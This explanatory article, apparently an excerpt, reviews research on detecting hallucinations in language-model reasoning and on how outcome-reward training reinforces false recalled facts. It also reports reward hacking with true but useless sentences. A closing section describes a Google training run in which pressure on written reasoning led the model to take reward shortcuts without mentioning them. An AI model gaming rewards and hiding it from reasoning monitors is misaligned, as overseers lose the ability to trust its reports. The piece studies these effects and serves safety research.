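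GPT-3.5 Turbo is also several generations out of date. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, tested the newer GPT-4.1 on nine sets of claims from people, templates and language models. Working from memory, it reached an average AUROC of 0.840. Three small open models averaged 0.720 when they reasoned from memory and 0.775 when they also received five search snippets for each claim. A strong model working from memory can therefore check claims better than a weak model with search results. But most of the claims didn't come from GPT-4.1, so the result doesn't show how well it catches its own mistakes. The result also doesn't show how much a recall step helps it.

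In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026), five small models answered multiple-choice questions and then rated whether each answer was correct, without a recall step. For Qwen2.5-7B on difficult science questions, this rating had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. On TruthfulQA, the rating reached only 0.667. For TinyLlama, the smallest model, it fell to 0.363 with one version of the prompt, which is worse than guessing. Self-checking seems least reliable on misconceptions, where the same error may affect both the answer and the rating.

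### Scoring the facts instead of the answer

If a recall step makes the answer look more certain, a detector may do better by measuring uncertainty in the recall step. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) supports this for models that reason about images. Uncertainty across the reasoning text predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.786, and the length of the text predicted them almost as well (0.776). Uncertainty in the final answer scored below 0.5, which means the models tended to be more certain when they were wrong.

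In the invented example, the model might give "1888" a probability of only 0.3, then give "Gladstone" a very high one because the false date supports it. A detector that scores only the answer would miss the error, while one that scores each fact would flag the date. Scoring each fact requires token probabilities for the recall step, which chatbot users usually can't see. The detector in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which follows a model's errors from step to step, requires even more access because it reads the model's internal activations.

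Detectors can also compare the reasoning with the answer. RACE, a detector described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), checks whether the reasoning is coherent, consistent, and compatible with the answer, and how uncertain the answer is. If a model has learned a date wrongly and confidently recalls 1888 where a reference book gives 1892, its response can pass all four checks, because "Gladstone" follows logically from "1888".

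## What happens when models are trained on their recall steps

Developers often train a model on its own attempts at questions, each of which includes a reasoning trace and an answer. If the model recalls a fact incorrectly in the trace but still answers correctly, training can make it more likely to repeat the error.

### How a right answer rewards the statements before it

An *outcome reward* is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times and a program scores the final answers. The program then calculates each attempt's *advantage*, which shows how its score compares with the others for that question:

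advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Training raises the probability of all the text in attempts with a positive advantage, and lowers it for attempts with a negative one.

In an invented example, a model makes eight attempts at the question about the Eiffel Tower and the prime minister. One attempt wrongly dates the tower to 1887 but gives the correct answer, "Salisbury". Another correctly dates it to 1889 but gets the year of Gladstone's return wrong and incorrectly answers "Gladstone". Because the program scored only the final answers, training makes the model more likely to write 1887 and less likely to write 1889.

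Training reinforces a right answer most strongly when right answers are rare. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 when six of the eight attempts are right, but 2.65 when only one is. So when the model makes a lucky guess on a hard question, training also strongly reinforces any false facts it recalled before answering.

### Testing whether models memorise their own false facts

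Atmakuru and Goyal tracked individual false facts through training. They used four Qwen models and two Olmo models, all open, with 4 to 30 billion weights. They trained each model on 3,609 questions from TriviaQA and, separately, on 3,609 from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles. For QuALITY, the models first studied the texts, then answered without seeing them.

For each training question, the researchers took one attempt that had reached the right answer and had GPT-4.1-mini look for a false fact in it. It compared the attempt with the original story or, for TriviaQA questions, searched the web. One researcher checked 200 of the facts it had flagged in the TriviaQA attempts and agreed that 98% were false. GPT-4.1-mini then turned each false fact into a multiple-choice question with the false fact as one of four options. If the false fact was that Mount Everest is in Arizona,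 the question would be where Mount Everest is.

The researchers put these questions to the model as it was before training and to eight versions saved along the way. If a is 1 when a version chooses the false fact and 0 when it doesn't, the *memorization score* is

m = (average of a over the versions saved after the reward) − (a for the last version saved before it).

They calculated the same score for two comparison groups. One was false facts that the models wrote, without earning a reward, when answering questions left out of training. The other came from attempts that ended in a wrong answer. The table gives the average change across the six models, in percentage points.

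| Source of the false facts | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a right answer | +5.66 | +4.01 |
| Questions left out of training | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Attempts with a wrong answer | −0.17 | −1.98 |

Across both datasets, the models became 4.83 points more likely to choose a false fact after it appeared in a rewarded attempt, compared with 0.17 points for false facts from wrong-answer attempts, which received no reward. It is hard to attribute the rise to training in general, because the unrewarded facts also came from training questions and the models chose them about as often as before. This comparison is less exact for QuALITY, where the models already chose the unrewarded facts about 6 points more often at the start, leaving less room for a rise. For TriviaQA, the starting gap was under 2 points and the result was similar.

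The reward mostly reinforced mistakes that the models were already prone to make. On TriviaQA, where guessing would give 25%, they chose the false fact 40.4% of the time before the reward and 44.4% afterwards. On QuALITY, the rate rose from 73.5% to 79.2%.

Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that chooses a false fact from a list would not necessarily state it in a free-form answer. The 4.83 points therefore do not measure a rise in the hallucination rate users would see. The lists also included the true answer for only 39 of the 200 TriviaQA questions that the researchers checked. Among those 39, the number of times the model chose the true answer fell from 27 to 15, while its choices of the false fact rose from 8 to 14. In another test, which had no answer options, the probability of the model generating the false fact rose sharply after the reward and stayed higher.

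### Retracted claims and "none of the above"

When a model is trained on its recall steps, it learns even the false claims it retracted. On TriviaQA, the memorization scores for retracted and unretracted claims differed by at most 0.18 points in any model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A researcher found that 87% of the "retracted" labels and 91% of the others were right, so labeling errors could not hide a large difference. The result fits the way the reward works, because training makes every part of a successful attempt more likely, including both the false claim and its retraction.

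The models also became worse at rejecting false facts. When the researchers replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above", the share of questions on which the models chose it fell by an average of 7.23 points after training with the reward. That share barely changed for facts from questions left out of training. Choosing "None of the above" is only roughly similar to saying "I don't know", which a model in an ordinary conversation would have to say without being given the option.

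False facts are common enough in successful attempts for this to matter. In attempts with right answers, 25–55% of reasoning sentences contained a false fact. On TriviaQA, that is three to five such sentences per attempt, but the count is approximate because a language model judged the sentences without searching the web.

The effect was generally largest for questions that the models rarely got right, as expected from the formula for the advantage. It lasted through a second pass over the training questions, after which the models still chose the false facts about as often as they had just after the reward. Developers often add a penalty to this kind of training for drifting too far from the original model. Here, the penalty reduced the average score on QuALITY by only 0.52 points.

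### The same reward improves recall

Ma and Hewitt also rewarded only the final answer when they trained GPT-OSS-20B to recall facts better. The model made eight attempts at each TriviaQA question. An answer earned 1 point if it exactly matched the reference answer and 0.5 if it contained the reference answer along with other words. A badly formatted answer lost 0.1. They then tested the model on five question sets, four of which it had not trained on.

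To test whether reinforcement learning was necessary, the researchers also trained a copy of the original model to imitate 40,000 of its own successful traces. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which had to match exactly for StrategyQA but could include some extra wording for the other scores.

| Questions | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
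| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| StrategyQA | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 |

All the gains from reinforcement learning are statistically significant except the one on SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions. The TriviaQA score rose by 9.9 points under the more lenient scoring and by 27.1 points under exact matching, but much of that extra gain probably came from the model learning to leave out unnecessary words.

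The reasoning seems important. When Ma and Hewitt trained the model to give the right answer after a stock phrase instead of reasoning, its exact-match score on TriviaQA was at most 21.6%, compared with 36.5% before any training.

### How both results can be true

Ma and Hewitt counted right answers, while Atmakuru and Goyal examined false statements made along the way. A model could correctly answer "Mount Everest" while misstating where the mountain is, and counting right answers would miss that error.

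One of Ma and Hewitt's examples shows that both effects could come from the same text. They asked which country's largest hydroelectric plant is the Manuel M. Torres Dam. The original model answered South Africa. The trained model suggested Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia, placed the dam on the Magdalena river, and finally answered Mexico, which is correct. This improved accuracy, but if the same attempt had occurred during training, it would have earned a full reward, which would have applied to the false locations too. Several of them end in question marks, but that may not help much if models memorise even the claims they retract.

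Atmakuru and Goyal's models also became more accurate while they memorised false facts. After two passes through the training questions, their accuracy on new questions had risen by an average of 8.93 points on QuALITY and 3.22 on TriviaQA.

An outcome reward can also discourage some false facts, since training lowers the probability of everything in an attempt that ends in a wrong answer. False recalled facts precede wrong answers more often than right ones, so the reward may suppress many errors while it strengthens others. Neither study measured whether the model's factual statements became more or less accurate overall. The 9.9-point gain is in a share of quiz questions, and the 4.83-point rise is in a share of false facts that the researchers had selected, so neither figure shows the overall change.

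Training a model on its recall steps probably makes its errors more consistent, so someone who checks a doubtful date by asking again in a new conversation would catch fewer of them.

### Rewarding each step

One remedy is to score the statements as well as the answer. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* for small reasoning models that answer questions from a supplied text.

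Their method, FaithRL, scores each sentence of the reasoning with HHEM-2.1, a program that detects statements a text does not support:

1. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1.
2. If the final answer is right, each supported sentence gets 1 and each unsupported sentence gets −1.
3. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the model goes back to the point just before it and tries again. Training then compares the two continuations.

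The first rule still punishes true statements that precede a wrong answer. The second stops a right answer from rewarding false ones.

Models can exploit such a reward by writing sentences that are true but useless, so FaithRL deducts points when a model keeps repeating itself. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a similar problem with rewarding long answers for being factual, since a model can earn the reward by writing accurate text about something else. The paper's reward also depends on how detailed and relevant the answer is.

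Nie and colleagues trained three models on 8,000 questions and tested them on five benchmarks. In the table, "supported" is the percentage of final answers that the text supported, according to a larger language model. "Accuracy" measures how closely each answer's wording matched the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Measure | Original | Outcome reward only | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
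| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supported | 66.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| | Accuracy | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Supported | 81.3 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| | Accuracy | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Supported | 90.1 | 81.8 | 91.5 |
| | Accuracy | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

The reasoning also became better supported. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5% before right answers and from 40.6% to 13.9% before wrong ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 8.3% to 5.4% before right answers and from 19.7% to 11.5% before wrong ones. Training used HHEM-2.1 to judge support, but a different model judged these results, so the improvement isn't just a matter of scoring well on HHEM-2.1. When the DeepSeek model was trained with an outcome reward alone, its final answers became better supported but its reasoning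 became worse.

Scoring the sentences was not enough by itself. When Nie and colleagues removed the third rule, the share of the DeepSeek model's answers that were supported fell to 67.2%, barely above the original 66.2%. Letting the model try again from the point of the error seems to have helped more than the penalty did.

The researchers also tested whether unsupported steps that precede right answers cause errors later. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions based on those steps, and the original DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59% of them. That figure is inflated because the researchers told GPT-5.2 to make the questions misleading and kept whichever of five candidates caused the most errors. On a set of such questions, 40.5% of the original model's answers were supported, compared with 52.9% after training with an outcome reward and 65.5% after FaithRL.

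### Obstacles in closed-book answering

FaithRL's checker needs only the supplied text, whereas a closed-book recall step could contain a fact about anything. Atmakuru and Goyal's TriviaQA training involved about 29,000 attempts per model, each roughly 12 sentences long, so a checker would have had to search the web for evidence on nearly 350,000 sentences per model. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* notes that VeriScore, an existing method for checking long answers, can take several minutes on a single response.

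The model is also trained on the checker's mistakes. On 200 human-labelled responses, HHEM-2.1 detected 83% of unsupported sentences with a precision of 86%, so about one in seven of its penalties would fall on a supported sentence. A web-based checker would also fail to find evidence for some true claims. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward that would treat these claims more fairly by giving a sentence 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither.

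Retracted claims are harder to score. Penalising them could discourage a model from trying out ideas and correcting itself, which is useful in mathematics, but not penalising them lets the model memorise them. Rewarding agreement between attempts requires no outside checker, though it would also reward a false date that the model recalls every time. Choosing clean traces at answer time avoids the training problem because it leaves the weights unchanged.

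### The risk of penalising visible text

A penalty on what a model writes can change the writing without changing the behaviour behind it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning and looked for shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended.

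During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure caused the drop in the first run.

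This finding is about shortcuts, so applying it to recalled facts is an inference. A model can take a shortcut without writing about it, and it may also be able to use a false date it has stored without writing it down. If a penalty for false recalled facts taught the model to leave such dates out, its recall accuracy would rise, but a checker would have less warning of a wrong answer. Developers could test for this by counting the checkable facts the model states before and after training, and by asking it directly about the facts it used to get wrong.
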